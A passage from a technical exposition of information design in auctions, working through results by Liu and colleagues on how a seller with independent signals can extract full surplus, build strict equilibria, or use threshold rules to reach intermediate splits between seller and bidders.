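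Independence is a narrow kind of privacy, however. A bidder's signal reveals nothing about what her rivals have been told, but it can reveal something about what the object is worth to them, as the rank signals do. Independence also doesn't protect the user's privacy, because full information satisfies the requirement and gives every advertiser whatever the data imply about her own value.

### Why independent signals cannot simply be mixed

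Requiring independence also rules out choosing between two kinds of signals by a public coin toss. Full information gives (B, R) = (1/3, 1/3) and the rank signals give (2/9, 4/9), so a fair coin toss between them would give (5/18, 7/18). But if the seller announces the result, each bidder knows which kind of signal the other has received, and the signals are no longer independent.

Keeping the result secret does not make the signals independent. The seller can scale the rank signals so that they lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and each bidder bids the number she receives. This is a best reply under either procedure, so it remains one when the bidder does not know which procedure the seller used. But each bidder's number falls in the middle third with probability 2/3, so if the numbers were independent, both would do so with probability 4/9. The actual probability is 5/9, because a number in the middle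 third makes it more likely that the seller used the rank signals for both bidders (own calculation).

Flipping a separate coin for each bidder also fails. Suppose the coins give bidder 1 her own value and bidder 2 a rank signal. Bidder 2's signal then depends on bidder 1's value. If bidder 1's value is 0.8, bidder 2 probably has the lower value, and her signal averages 0.47. If bidder 1's value is 0.2, it averages 0.53. The outcome is also inefficient, since a bidder who knows her value is 0.7 outbids a rival whose value is 0.9 but whose rank signal cannot exceed 2/3 (own calculation).

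The set of independent-signal structures is not convex, because mixing two of them may produce signals that are not independent. Liu and colleagues therefore point out that the efficient outcomes available with independent signals do not obviously form a connected part of the frontier. Even if a seller can reach two points on the frontier, each point between them requires its own independent-signal structure.

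## How can the seller take the whole surplus with independent signals?

The correlated signals that leave the bidders no surplus also reveal to each bidder almost exactly which signal her rival received. The seller can avoid this side effect, because Liu and colleagues show (Theorem 3.1) that independent signals also admit an efficient equilibrium with revenue W. The result covers every symmetric distribution of values, including correlated ones, as long as the highest value is not constant.

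The seller takes the whole surplus by choosing what winning reveals about the object's value to the winner. Cremer and McLean's side bets cannot explain this result, because when signals are independent, a bidder's own signal does not change her beliefs about her rivals' signals.

### Two conditions that leave the bidders nothing

Suppose that every bidder bids her signal. Liu and colleagues impose two conditions, which must hold for every combination of signals that can occur:

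- Winner dominance: the bidder with the highest signal certainly has the highest value.
- No rent: given all the signals, the expected value of the bidder with the highest signal equals the second-highest signal.

Winner dominance makes the outcome efficient. Under the no-rent condition, the winner pays what the object is worth to her on average, so bidder surplus is zero. The remaining step is to show that no bidder gains from bidding differently.

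Take a bidder with signal x, and let y be the highest of her rivals' signals. If she bids x, she wins when y is below x and pays y for an object worth y to her on average, so her average gain is zero. When y is above x, she loses and gains nothing.

If she bids less than x, the result changes only when y lies between her new bid and x. She then fails to win an object worth y that she would have bought for y, so she is no better or worse off.

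If she bids more than x, the result changes only when y lies between x and her new bid. She then wins at price y, but a rival has the highest signal, so by winner dominance that rival's value is at least as high as hers. The rival's expected value equals the second-highest signal, which is at most y. Her own expected value is therefore at most y, so she cannot gain by winning.

Bidding one's signal is thus an equilibrium, and it satisfies the rule against bids that are certain to exceed the bidder's value. If her signal is 0.8 and the highest rival signal is 0.79, her value averages 0.79, so she cannot rule out a value of 0.79 or more. The same reasoning applies to any possible highest rival signal below 0.8 (own calculation).

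The proof compares payoffs separately for each combination of signals and never uses a bidder's beliefs about her rivals. The same bids would therefore remain an equilibrium even if everyone saw all the signals before bidding (own calculation), so independence makes no difference to the incentives. The correlated signals from the previous section also satisfy both conditions, and the difficulty is finding independent signals that do.

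The no-rent condition also explains why the information rent disappears. Once the winner knows that she has won and at what price, her own signal gives her no further information about her value, so she has no private knowledge to profit from. Under full information, by contrast, she knows her value whatever the price.

### The running example

For two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], Liu and colleagues describe the signals with a joint density, which is equivalent to a simple procedure (own calculation). Let v be the higher of the two values.

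1. Draw a number s uniformly between 1/2 and (1 + v)/2, and send it to the bidder with the lower value.
2. Draw a number h uniformly between s and 1, and send it to the bidder with the higher value.

If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, s lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose s is 0.6 and h is 0.75. Bidder 1 wins, pays 0.6 and gains 0.2. If s had been 0.88, she would have paid 0.88 and lost 0.08. The lower value affects only who receives which number.

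The signals are independent, although s depends on v and h depends on s. The higher value has density 2v. Given v, the density of s is 2/v, and given s, the density of h is 1/(1 − s). The product is

2v × 2/v × 1/(1 − s) = 4/(1 − s), for v between 2s − 1 and 1.

The range of v has length 2(1 − s), so integrating over v gives a density of 8 for every pair with 1/2 ≤ s ≤ h ≤ 1. Two independent numbers, uniform on [1/2, 1] and sorted by size, have the same density. As with the rank signals, each bidder is equally likely to receive the larger signal, so the two signals are independent and uniform on [1/2, 1].

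Since 4/(1 − s) does not contain v, the winner's value given both signals is uniform on [2s − 1, 1]. The midpoint is s, the price, so the no-rent condition holds. Winner dominance holds because the bidder with the higher value always receives the larger number.

Starting from the signals instead gives the right distribution of values. The lower of the two signals, s, has density 8(1 − s), and given s, the winner's value has density 1/(2(1 − s)) on its interval, so their joint density is 4. A winner's value of v is possible for every s from 1/2 to (1 + v)/2, a range of length v/2. Its density is therefore 4 × v/2 = 2v, which is the density of the higher of two uniform values. The lower signal averages 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, so revenue is W.

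### What a bidder knows when she bids

Suppose a bidder receives the signal 0.8. Her rival's signal could be anything between 0.5 and 1, and what winning would be worth to her depends on it (own calculation):

| Rival's signal | Result of bidding 0.8 | Average worth of the object to her | Price if she wins | Average gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | wins | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | wins | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
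| 0.9 | loses | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The last row uses Liu and colleagues' result that the loser's value averages half her signal. The bidder wins with probability 0.6, and her value then averages 0.65. Across wins and losses, her value averages 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.55, yet she bids 0.8. A bidder with signal x expects her value to be x − 1/4, so everyone bids 1/4 more than her expected value (own calculation). Overbidding does not hurt her on average, because winning raises her estimate of her value, and raises it more when the price is higher.

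Each bidder does know a good deal about who has the higher value. A test by He and colleagues shows whether two people could learn more about a yes-or-no fact while their signals stay independent. Let F₁ and F₂ be the distributions of the probabilities that the two people assign to the fact. Neither person can learn more without the other learning less if and only if F₁(x) = 1 − F₂⁻¹(1 − x). Here the fact is that bidder 1 has the higher value. Given their signals s₁ and s₂, bidder 1 assigns it probability 2s₁ − 1 and bidder 2 assigns it 2 − 2s₂. Both probabilities are uniform on [0,1], so both sides of the equation equal x (own calculation). The seller therefore takes the whole surplus while hiding no more about who has the higher value than independence requires.

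As with the correlated signals, the bidders break even only on average. A winner with value v pays 1/2 + v/4 on average, so she gains (3v − 2)/4. With a value of 0.9 she gains 0.175, and with a value of 0.5 she loses 0.125. The price is never below 1/2, so anyone who wins with a value below 1/2 overpays. This happens in a quarter of all sales (own calculation). Such a winner accepted the risk because she did not know her value when she bid. The scheme would fail if winners could inspect the object and then cancel the purchase.

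### A shortcut when values are independent

We can build the same outcome directly from the full-information auction, with a construction that works for any number of bidders and any continuous distribution F (own calculation). Let m(u) be the average of a value given only that it exceeds u. For uniform values, m(u) = (1 + u)/2.

The seller replaces the highest value on the list with a new draw from the part of F above the second-highest value. Each bidder then receives m(x), where x is her number on the new list. If bidder 1's value is 0.8 and bidder 2's is 0.5, the seller replaces 0.8 with a number drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1, say 0.7. Bidder 1 then receives m(0.7) = 0.85 and bidder 2 receives m(0.5) = 0.75, so bidder 1 wins and pays 0.75.

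The fresh draw leaves the highest number with the same bidder, so the outcome is efficient. It also leaves the signals independent. If bidder 1 has the highest value, then given the other values, hers follows F conditional on exceeding the second-highest value. The fresh draw comes from this same distribution, so the new list has the same joint distribution as the old one, whose entries are independent.

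Someone who sees all the signals can work out the second-highest value, u. The winner's signal comes from a fresh draw and gives her no further information about the winner's actual value. She knows only that this value exceeds u, so she expects it to be m(u), which is also the price. Both conditions hold, and revenue is W.

In the full-information auction, the winner pays u and keeps an average rent of m(u) − u. The new signals raise the price by this average rent. The winner is still willing to pay because she no longer learns from her signal how far above u her value is.

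With uniform values, the signals are uniform on [1/2, 1], as in the example from Liu and colleagues. For two bidders, the two schemes differ only in what the loser's signal s implies about her value. Here it implies that her value is exactly 2s − 1, while in their version her value is uniformly distributed between zero and the winner's value. With ten uniform bidders, the shortcut raises revenue from 9/11 to 10/11.

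This method does not work when values are correlated, because the new list would be just as correlated as the old one. Liu and colleagues therefore need a different method for their general theorem. Both methods require the seller to compare the values before sending the signals, because signals that depend only on the recipient's own value cannot extract the whole surplus.

### The general construction

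Liu and colleagues start with the price and work backwards to the signals. They choose signals whose second-highest value has a convenient distribution, then match the winner's value to it.

1. Condition on who wins. If several bidders share the highest value, a fair draw picks one of them. By symmetry, each bidder wins with probability 1/N, and the winner's value has the distribution of the highest value, with mean W.
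2. Choose an interval from a to a + L, and let all N signals be independent and uniform on it. The second-highest signal then averages a + L(N − 1)/(N + 1). Choose a so that this equals W.
3. Couple the winner's value with the second-highest signal, meaning that the two get a joint distribution. Each keeps its own distribution, and whenever the second-highest signal is t, the winner's value must average t.
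4. Draw the other bidders' values from their distribution given the winner's value, without regard to the signals.
5. Do this once for each possible winner, and give the N resulting joint distributions equal weight.

The last step averages the N parts of the construction, which makes the signals independent. In the part where bidder 1 wins, her signal is always the highest, so the signals are dependent. They are spread evenly over all combinations in which her signal is highest. Together, the N parts cover every combination of signals evenly, so the signals are independent overall, even though mixing two information structures usually destroys independence. The averaging also restores the original distribution of values.

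To illustrate the coupling, suppose each of two values is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The highest value is then 1 with probability 3/4, so W = 3/4. Let the signals be uniform on [5/8, 1], so that the lower one averages 5/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. If the lower signal is t, let the winner's value be 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. The winner's value then averages t, as required, and equals 1 with overall probability 3/4, the same as the highest value.

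To do this, the seller looks at the highest value and then draws the price. When the highest value is 1, the seller multiplies the usual likelihood of a price t by t/(3/4). When it is 0, the factor is (1 − t)/(1/4). A price of 0.9 is therefore 1.2 times as likely as usual in the first case and 0.4 times as likely in the second. Revenue is 3/4, compared with 1/4 under full information (own calculation).

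With more than two possible values, the coupling is not always possible. The second-highest signal has to be less spread out than the winner's value, since each possible price is an average of several possible values, and averaging removes extremes. The precise condition is that the price be a mean-preserving contraction of the winner's value V. If X is the price, the two must have the same mean, and

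E[max(0, x − X)] ≤ E[max(0, x − V)] for every number x.

Each side is the average amount by which a quantity falls below x, counting zero when it doesn't. Sinander (2026), in *Not Strassen's theorem*, gives a short proof that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. For any uncertain quantity, some signal produces a given distribution of expected values if and only if that distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the quantity's distribution. The result requires only a source of randomness independent of the quantity, which the seller has.

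Sinander objects to crediting this result to a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965. Strassen's theorem lets one choose the uncertain quantity along with the signal, as long as the quantity has the right distribution. The seller cannot choose the bidders' values, so needs a rule that works for the values they actually have. Proving this stronger result takes a further step, though the condition on the distributions is the same. Sinander finds versions of the stronger result in work by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya from 1929 and by Blackwell from 1951.

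### Why a short interval always works

As L shrinks, the price approaches W, while the spread of the winner's value stays the same. Liu and colleagues use this limit to show that a sufficiently short interval satisfies the condition. A direct bound makes the argument explicit (own calculation).

Let d = E[max(0, W − V)], the average amount by which the winner's value falls short of its mean. This is positive unless V is constant. There are three cases to check:

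- If x is below the interval, the price is never below x, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero.
- If x is above the interval, the price is always below x, so the left-hand side is x − W. The right-hand side is at least as large, because max(0, x − V) is never less than x − V.
- If x is inside the interval, the left-hand side is at most L. The right-hand side equals d at x = W and changes by at most L within the interval, so it is at least d − L.

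The condition therefore holds whenever L is at most d/2.

This bound is conservative. In the running example, d = 8/81, so the bound guarantees only intervals up to about 0.05 in length, but the interval [1/2, 1], which is ten times as long, also works. It is the longest possible interval, because matching the mean puts the top at 2/3 + 2L/3, which exceeds 1 when L is above 1/2. Every shorter interval works too, since shortening the interval only moves the prices proportionately closer to 2/3 (own calculation).

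The choice of L changes how risky each sale is but not how the surplus is divided. With L = 1/2, the price ranges from 0.5 to 1. With L = 0.03, it stays between about 0.657 and 0.687. Revenue averages 2/3 in both cases.

### The bidders have no reason to bid that much

The equilibrium's main weakness is that a bidder gains nothing by following it. Any bid below her signal also gives her zero, so bidding her signal is only one of several best replies. Liu and colleagues concede that the equilibrium may not be stable.

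In the running example, there is another equilibrium with the same signals, in which bidder 1 bids her signal and bidder 2 always bids zero. Bidder 2 cannot do better, because any bid up to her signal gives her zero on average and any higher bid risks a loss. Bidder 1 gets the object for free, so she has no reason to change her bid either. Revenue is zero and total welfare is only 1/2, as in the lopsided equilibrium under full information (own calculation).

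Any choice of signals that gives the seller the whole surplus leaves bidders indifferent between their equilibrium bids and bidding zero. A bidder can guarantee herself a gain of at least zero by bidding zero, so her expected gain in equilibrium cannot be negative after any signal. If total bidder surplus is zero, each bidder's expected gain must be zero after every signal, except those with probability zero, and bidding zero is then always a best reply (own calculation). The seller can collect exactly W only if bidders choose high bids that bring them no benefit.

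Leaving the bidders a little of the surplus can make the equilibrium strict, meaning that every bidder would do worse with any bid other than her equilibrium bid. By Theorem 3.2 of Liu and colleagues, for every ε > 0 there are independent signals with a strict, efficient equilibrium in which revenue is at least W − ε.

In the running example, multiplying every signal by 0.99 is enough. If the lower of the original signals is s, the winner now pays 0.99s for an object worth s to her on average. A bidder who bid less than her new signal would miss some of these small gains. If she bid more, she would sometimes beat a rival whose original signal exceeded her own, and would then pay more than 0.99 times her original signal for an object worth half that signal to her on average. Revenue is 0.66, and the bidders share about 0.007 (own calculation).

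The general proof adjusts the no-rent condition instead. Liu and colleagues put all signals in an interval of length at most ε and let the winner's expected value differ slightly from the price. When the price is below the midpoint between the bottom of the interval and the winner's signal, the winner loses a little on average, and when it is above, she gains a little more.

Suppose there are two bidders, ε is 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.72, and one bidder receives the signal 0.70. Her midpoint is 0.67. On average, she loses 0.00025 if she wins at a price of 0.65 and gains 0.001 if she wins at 0.68 (own calculation). Her only best bid is her signal. A bid between 0.67 and 0.70 would give up some of the profitable wins, and a bid below 0.67 would keep only unprofitable ones. If she bid more than 0.70, she would sometimes beat a rival with a higher signal and lose money.

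The rank signals from the first section, scaled to lie between W − ε and W, give a simpler proof (own calculation). With more than two bidders, the seller deals out all but the largest number at random. The winner expects the object to be worth W, which is always more than the price. A losing bidder's expected value is less than W, provided the values are not always equal, so it is also less than every possible price when ε is small enough. Each bidder therefore strictly prefers to win when her number is the largest and to lose otherwise, and bidding her number achieves this.

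The seller can thus come arbitrarily close to full extraction by telling the bidders only how they probably rank. The finer matching of values to prices in Theorem 3.1 is needed only to extract the last ε, and it leaves the bidders indifferent.

Strictness gives the seller limited protection, though, because if bidder surplus is at most ε, the bidders together lose at most ε by not taking part. With the signals multiplied by 0.99, each bidder expects to gain about 0.003, so a bidding cost of 0.01 would keep her away (own calculation).

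### When the highest value is constant

Theorem 3.1 excludes distributions in which the highest value is always the same. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two bidders values the object at 1, and the other values it at 0, so the highest value is always 1. To collect all of it, the seller needs the lower of the two bids to always equal 1. Neither bidder may bid above 1, so both must always bid 1. The auction then ends in a tie, and half the time the object goes to the bidder who values it at 0.

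Liu and colleagues show that the seller can still come as close as desired to taking the whole surplus. In this example, bidder 2 could always receive the signal 0.99, while bidder 1 receives 0.995 if her value is 1 and 0.985 otherwise. The two signals are independent because bidder 2's is constant. The bidder with value 1 always wins and pays 0.99 or 0.985. The rank signals also work here.

This exception hardly matters with independent private values. If the bidders' values are independent draws from one distribution and the highest is always the same, then every value must equal that constant (own calculation). Any bidder is then an efficient winner, and if everyone bids the constant, the seller collects all of W without sending any signals.

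## How are the outcomes between the two benchmarks reached?

In the running example, full information leaves the bidders 1/3 and the extraction signals leave them nothing. Independent signals can also leave them any amount in between. Liu and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.2) that if values are independent, then for every split with B + R = W and B no larger than B_F, the bidder surplus under full information, some independent signals have an efficient equilibrium that produces that split.

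Liu and colleagues let each bidder's value determine which kind of signal she gets. Bidders with high values learn what the object is worth to them, and bidders with low values get extraction-type signals. A public coin toss between the two schemes would give the right averages, but it would make the signals dependent. An entry fee would also work, but this seller cannot change the auction rules.

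### The threshold rule

The seller picks a threshold t. Call a bidder high if her value is above t and low if it is below t, and suppose for now that F is continuous, so that no value equals t exactly. The seller then looks at all the values and follows one of two procedures:

1. If every bidder is low, the seller sends the extraction signals that would suit values drawn only from the part of F below t. These signals are uniform on some interval that does not extend above t. Call it the low interval.
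2. If at least one bidder is high, each high bidder receives her own value. Each low bidder receives a random number drawn uniformly from the low interval, separately from everything else.

Each bidder bids the number she receives.

Take the running example with t = 0.5. For values between 0 and 1, the extraction signals ran from 0.5 to 1. Halving everything gives extraction signals for values between 0 and 0.5, so the low interval runs from 0.25 to 0.5. Three sales might go as follows (own calculation):

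| Values | Signals | Price | Price under full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.42 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the second sale, 0.4 is a random draw from the low interval and does not depend on the value of 0.3. In the third sale, the seller compares the two values and gives the larger number to the bidder who values the object at 0.4.

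The rule gives the full-information outcome at t = 0, where every bidder is high, and full extraction at t = 1, where every bidder is low. It hides low values and reveals high ones. In contrast, *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (2026) gives an example in which each signal depends only on the recipient's own value, and the revenue-maximising seller reveals low values and pools high ones, which reduces efficiency.

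### Why the signals are independent

The seller chooses a procedure after seeing every bidder's value. If the seller simply told low bidders their values whenever a rival was high, a bidder's signal would reveal information about which procedure the seller used. With t = 0.5, a bidder who received 0.1 would know that her rival was high, because the extraction signals are never below 0.25. A bidder who received 0.4 would raise her probability that her rival was low from 1/2 to 2/3 (own calculation).

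The random draws in the second procedure prevent this. A low bidder's signal is uniform on the low interval whether or not anyone else is high, so she learns nothing from it about whether she has a high rival.

To check independence for two bidders, suppose first that bidder 1 receives a signal above t. This signal is her own value, which is independent of bidder 2's value. Bidder 2's value is therefore above t with probability 1 − F(t), and her signal then follows F conditional on exceeding t. Otherwise, her signal is uniform on the low interval.

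Now suppose bidder 1 receives a number in the low interval. She learns that she is low, which again gives her no information about bidder 2's value, and her exact number is equally likely under either procedure. Bidder 2 is still high with probability 1 − F(t). If bidder 2 is low, the two extraction signals are independent, so bidder 2's signal is uniform on the low interval. Bidder 1 therefore holds the same beliefs about bidder 2's signal whatever number she receives. The same argument applies to more bidders.

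This reasoning uses the independence of values twice. Knowing that one bidder's value is high must not change the probability that another's is, and knowing a high bidder's exact value must not help anyone guess another high value. Both conditions fail when values are correlated. In Myerson's example, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and their values match with probability 2/3. If the threshold is 50, a bidder who received a signal of 100 would think her rival's value is high with probability 2/3, while a bidder with a low signal would think so with probability 1/3.

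It can help to imagine the seller drawing the signals before the values. In an example from He and colleagues, three people receive independent yes-or-no signals about a fact that is true exactly when most of the signals are "yes". Each signal is informative about the fact but reveals nothing about the other signals. In the auction, the seller could draw N independent signals, each uniform on the low interval with probability F(t) and otherwise drawn from F above t. High signals would become their recipients' values. If any signal was high, the low bidders' values would be separate draws from F below t. If none was, the extraction scheme would supply all the values. A real seller has to start from the values, but the joint distribution of signals and values is the same whichever is drawn first (own calculation).

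Tossing a separate coin for each bidder makes the signals dependent and the outcome inefficient. Under the threshold rule, a low-value bidder's signal is pure noise whenever a rival's value is high, and a bidder who does not learn her value always has a lower value than one who does.

### Why each bidder bids her signal

A high bidder knows her value, so bidding it is weakly dominant.

A low bidder does not know her value or whether any rival is high. If a rival is high, that rival bids more than t, so the low bidder would have to pay more than t to win an object worth less than t to her, and she does better to lose. If all her rivals are low, the signals satisfy winner dominance and the no-rent condition, so she cannot gain by changing her bid. Bidding her signal is optimal in both cases, so she does not need to know which one she is in.

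Suppose that t is 0.5 and a bidder receives 0.4. Her position depends on her rival's signal (own calculation):

| Rival's signal | Result of bidding 0.4 | Average worth of the object to her | Price if she won | Average gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | wins | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.45 | loses | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | loses | 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.45 |

Her value averages about 0.26 over everything her rival might receive. She can safely bid 0.4 because she wins only when her rival is also low and has a lower value than she does.

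Liu and colleagues describe a low bidder as indifferent among all bids up to t. This is true of bids below her signal, but a bid between her signal and t can do worse because it may beat a low rival with a higher signal, as in the second row. The slip is harmless because overbidding is less attractive than the proof assumes (own calculation).

The outcome is efficient. If the highest signal is above t, it equals the value of the bidder who receives it. Any other bidder with a signal above t has a lower value, and bidders with signals in the low interval have values below t. If every signal is in the low interval, winner dominance ensures that the bidder with the highest signal has the highest value.

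### How the threshold divides the gains

Let v₁ be the highest value and v₂ the second-highest. Let ω be the average highest value when all N bidders are low. The extraction signals make the second-highest signal average ω, so if the low interval is very short, every low bidder bids approximately ω. The surplus then depends on how many of the two highest values are above t:

- If both are above t, the winner pays v₂ and gains v₁ − v₂, as under full information.
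- If only v₁ is above t, the winner pays about ω and gains about v₁ − ω.
- If neither is above t, the winner pays on average what the object is worth to her and gains nothing on average.

Total bidder surplus is therefore

B(t) = E[(v₁ − v₂); v₂ > t] + E[(v₁ − ω); v₁ > t > v₂],

where each term counts only the sales that meet the condition after the semicolon.

With t = 0.5 in the running example, ω is 1/3, and the three cases work out as follows (own calculation):

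| Values above t | Probability | Average price, full information | Average price, threshold rule | Bidders' average gain, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| one | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| none | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

Revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12, and bidder surplus falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Half of the seller's additional revenue comes from sales in which one bidder is high, even though the winner of such a sale knows her value exactly.

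A high bidder with a low rival pays more than under full information because the rival bids more. Under full information, a rival with a value below 0.5 bids 1/4 on average. Under the threshold rule, the same rival bids about 1/3, because her bid can win only against another low bidder, and the object is worth 1/3 on average to the winner of that contest. When she faces a high bidder, she loses, but her bid still sets the price. The seller can't get her to bid 1/3 against low rivals and 1/4 against high ones without a signal that tells her which kind she faces.

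With more bidders, the threshold rule raises the average price when one bidder has a high value. Under full information, the price is then the highest of N − 1 low values. Under the threshold rule, it is ω, the average of the highest of N low values, which is larger than the average full-information price because the maximum is taken over one more value.

This comparison leads to a simple formula for any continuous F (own calculation). Let G be the average gap between the highest and second-highest of N low values. Strike one value at random from such a list. With probability 1/N it is the highest, and the maximum drops by the gap. Otherwise the maximum stays the same. The highest of N − 1 low values is therefore lower by G/N on average. This is the seller's gain over full information when exactly one bidder is high, and the gain when none is high is G. The two cases have probabilities N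 F(t)ᴺ⁻¹(1 − F(t)) and F(t)ᴺ, so the total increase in revenue is

F(t)ᴺ⁻¹(1 − F(t)) G + F(t)ᴺ G = F(t)ᴺ⁻¹ G.

The integral used earlier for the average gap turns this into

F(t)ᴺ⁻¹ G = ∫₀ᵗ N F(x)ᴺ⁻¹ (1 − F(x)/F(t)) dx.

Raising t widens the range of integration and increases the integrand, so a higher threshold never lowers revenue. When t reaches the top of the distribution, F(t) is 1 and the integral equals B_F, so the seller takes all the surplus that the bidders had under full information.

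### Uniform values

If values are uniform on [0,1], the average gap among N values below t is t/(N + 1), and F(t)ᴺ⁻¹ is tᴺ⁻¹. With very short low intervals, the threshold rule therefore gives

R = (N − 1 + tᴺ)/(N + 1), B = (1 − tᴺ)/(N + 1).

For two bidders, R = (1 + t²)/3 and B = (1 − t²)/3 (own calculation):

| Threshold t | Revenue | Bidder surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
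| 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 |

The seller moves the outcome a fraction θ of the way from full information to full extraction by setting the threshold t to the N-th root of θ. To move it halfway, the seller sets t = 0.707 with two bidders and about 0.933 with ten. With ten bidders, a threshold of 0.5 raises revenue by less than 0.0001. At least two of the ten values are above 0.5 in about 99% of sales, and in those sales the price is the same as under full information.

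All the surplus goes to high bidders. With two bidders, a high bidder with value v expects to gain v²/2 − t²/6, compared with v²/2 under full information. The loss of t²/6 is the same whatever her value, and equals the probability t of meeting a low rival times the price increase of t/6 in that case. When t is 0.5, a bidder with value 0.8 expects to gain about 0.28, down from 0.32 under full information (own calculation).

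Myerson's envelope argument gives the same answer for these bidders. Since the outcome is still efficient, a bidder with value v still wins with probability v. The expected gain of a bidder who knows her value must therefore rise with v at the same rate as under full information. The seller can only lower its starting level.

Bidders with low values break even as a group. With t = 0.5, a bidder with value 0.2 loses about 0.027 on average and one with value 0.45 gains about 0.053, because both pay about 1/3 whenever they win (own calculation). They cannot act on this difference because they do not know their values when they bid.

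### When many bidders can have exactly the threshold value

So far, the share of low bidders has changed smoothly with t, but it jumps if some value has positive probability. Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 makes the bidders with value 1 high and those with value 0 low, which gives the full-information outcome, with revenue of 1/4. A threshold above 1 makes everyone low and gives the seller all of W, which is 3/4, so no threshold gives revenue strictly between 1/4 and 3/4.

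Liu and colleagues solve this by splitting the probability at t. A bidder whose value is exactly t counts as high with probability q and as low otherwise. The seller makes a separate secret draw for each such bidder, so the signals remain independent.

In the example, set t = 1 and q = 2/3. Each bidder is then high with probability 1/3. A low bidder has a value of 1 with probability 1/4, so the highest of two low values averages 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. If both bidders are high, the price is 1. Otherwise it is about 7/16. Revenue is therefore

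1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 7/16 = 1/2,

and the bidders get 1/4. For any q, bidder surplus is q/(4 − 2q), which rises continuously from 0 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1 (own calculation).

The outcome remains efficient. If two bidders have value 1, but one counts as high and the other as low, the high one wins, which is efficient because their values are equal. The low one has no reason to outbid her rival, since she would have to pay 1 for an object worth at most 1 to her.

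### From approximate to exact splits

The seller can reach every split by moving gradually from full information to full extraction. At each possible value, she lowers q continuously from 1 to 0, which changes bidders with that value from high to low. She then raises t to the next possible value and resets q to 1. This step doesn't change which bidders are high or low, because no bidder has a value strictly between the two. Bidder surplus therefore changes continuously from B_F to 0, passing through every amount in between.

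In their version of this argument, Liu and colleagues use the limit of the surplus as the length of the low interval goes to zero. The seller cannot use a zero-length interval, because all low bidders would then bid the same amount and a random draw would decide which of them won. With any positive length, the surplus differs slightly from the formula's value.

The difference is easy to calculate in the running example. Let L be the length of the low interval. The lower of two low signals has to average 2t/3, so a single low signal averages 2t/3 + L/6. A high bidder with a low rival pays this larger amount. Since exactly one bidder is high with probability 2t(1 − t), the exact bidder surplus is

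B = (1 − t²)/3 − t(1 − t)L/3.

This holds for L up to t/2. For larger L, the interval would extend above t (own calculation). With t = 0.5 and the interval from 0.25 to 0.5, the bidders get about 0.229 instead of 0.25.

The seller can make up for the difference by lowering the threshold. If she always uses L = t/2, the bidders' exact surplus is (2 − 3t² + t³)/6. This falls continuously from 1/3 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, so it takes every value in between. For example, to leave the bidders a surplus of 1/4, she sets t at about 0.442 and L at about 0.221.

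The same repair works for any number of bidders and any continuous F (own calculation). When exactly one bidder is high, the price is the highest of N − 1 low signals, which exceeds ω by L(N − 1)/(N(N + 1)) on average. This lowers the surplus below the formula's value by F(t)ᴺ⁻¹(1 − F(t))L(N − 1)/(N + 1).

Let d be the average amount by which the highest of N low values falls short of its mean, counting zero when it is above the mean. The seller can use L = d/2 by the bound from the extraction argument. This length varies continuously with t, so the exact surplus does too, and it still runs from B_F to 0. The low interval also stays below t, because its top is less than L above ω and d is at most t − ω. The bound on d holds because a quantity exceeds its mean by as much on average as it falls short of it.

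### How firm are these equilibria?

The equilibria behind Theorem 5.2 need not be strict. Low bidders would do equally well by bidding zero, as under full extraction. Liu and colleagues show that strict equilibria exist close to the seller-optimal outcome, but they do not show this for the splits between the two benchmarks.

This matters for revenue. If t = 0.5 and the low interval is very short, there is also an equilibrium in which bidder 2 bids zero whenever she is low and everyone otherwise bids her signal. Bidder 2 has nothing to gain from a higher bid, and bidder 1 is happy to win for free. Revenue is then about 1/4, less than both the 5/12 the seller was aiming for and the 1/3 that full information would have raised (own calculation).

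In the running example, the seller can make the equilibrium strict here too by using L = t/2 and multiplying only the low signals by 0.99. Low bidders then strictly prefer to bid their signals, for the same reasons as under near-full extraction. A high bidder strictly prefers to bid her value because her rival's value can fall anywhere between t and 1, so any other bid has some chance of missing a profitable purchase or making an unprofitable one.

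With this change, bidder surplus varies continuously from 1/3 at t = 0 to about 0.007 at t = 1. A factor closer to 1 brings the lower end arbitrarily close to zero. For two uniform bidders, every split between the benchmarks except full extraction can therefore be reached in a strict equilibrium (own calculation).

This does not extend directly to distributions with finitely many values, the case Liu and colleagues' proofs cover. If values can only be 0 or 1, a bidder who knows her value is 1 does as well bidding 0.5 as bidding 1, because she still beats a rival who bids 0 and would gain nothing from beating one who bids 1. So even under full information, there is no strict equilibrium in which bidders bid their values.

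A strict equilibrium also doesn't have to be the only one. With t = 0.5 and the adjusted signals, bidder 1 could bid 0.5 and bidder 2 could bid zero after every low signal. Bidder 2 would have to pay 0.5 to win, which is more than the object can be worth to her, so she has no reason to bid more. Revenue would be 7/24, again below the full-information level (own calculation).

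## Can buyers get more than they do under full information?

The threshold rule covers every efficient division in which the bidders get no more than their full-information surplus. The frontier continues beyond that point, up to the corner where the bidders keep all of W. With independent signals they cannot reach that corner, but in the running example their surplus can rise from 0.333 under full information to about 0.571.

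### Why the bidders cannot have everything

If the bidders keep all of W, revenue is zero, so the second-highest bid is zero in every sale. Theorem 4.1 of Liu and colleagues rules this out for independent signals whenever two bidders can have different values.

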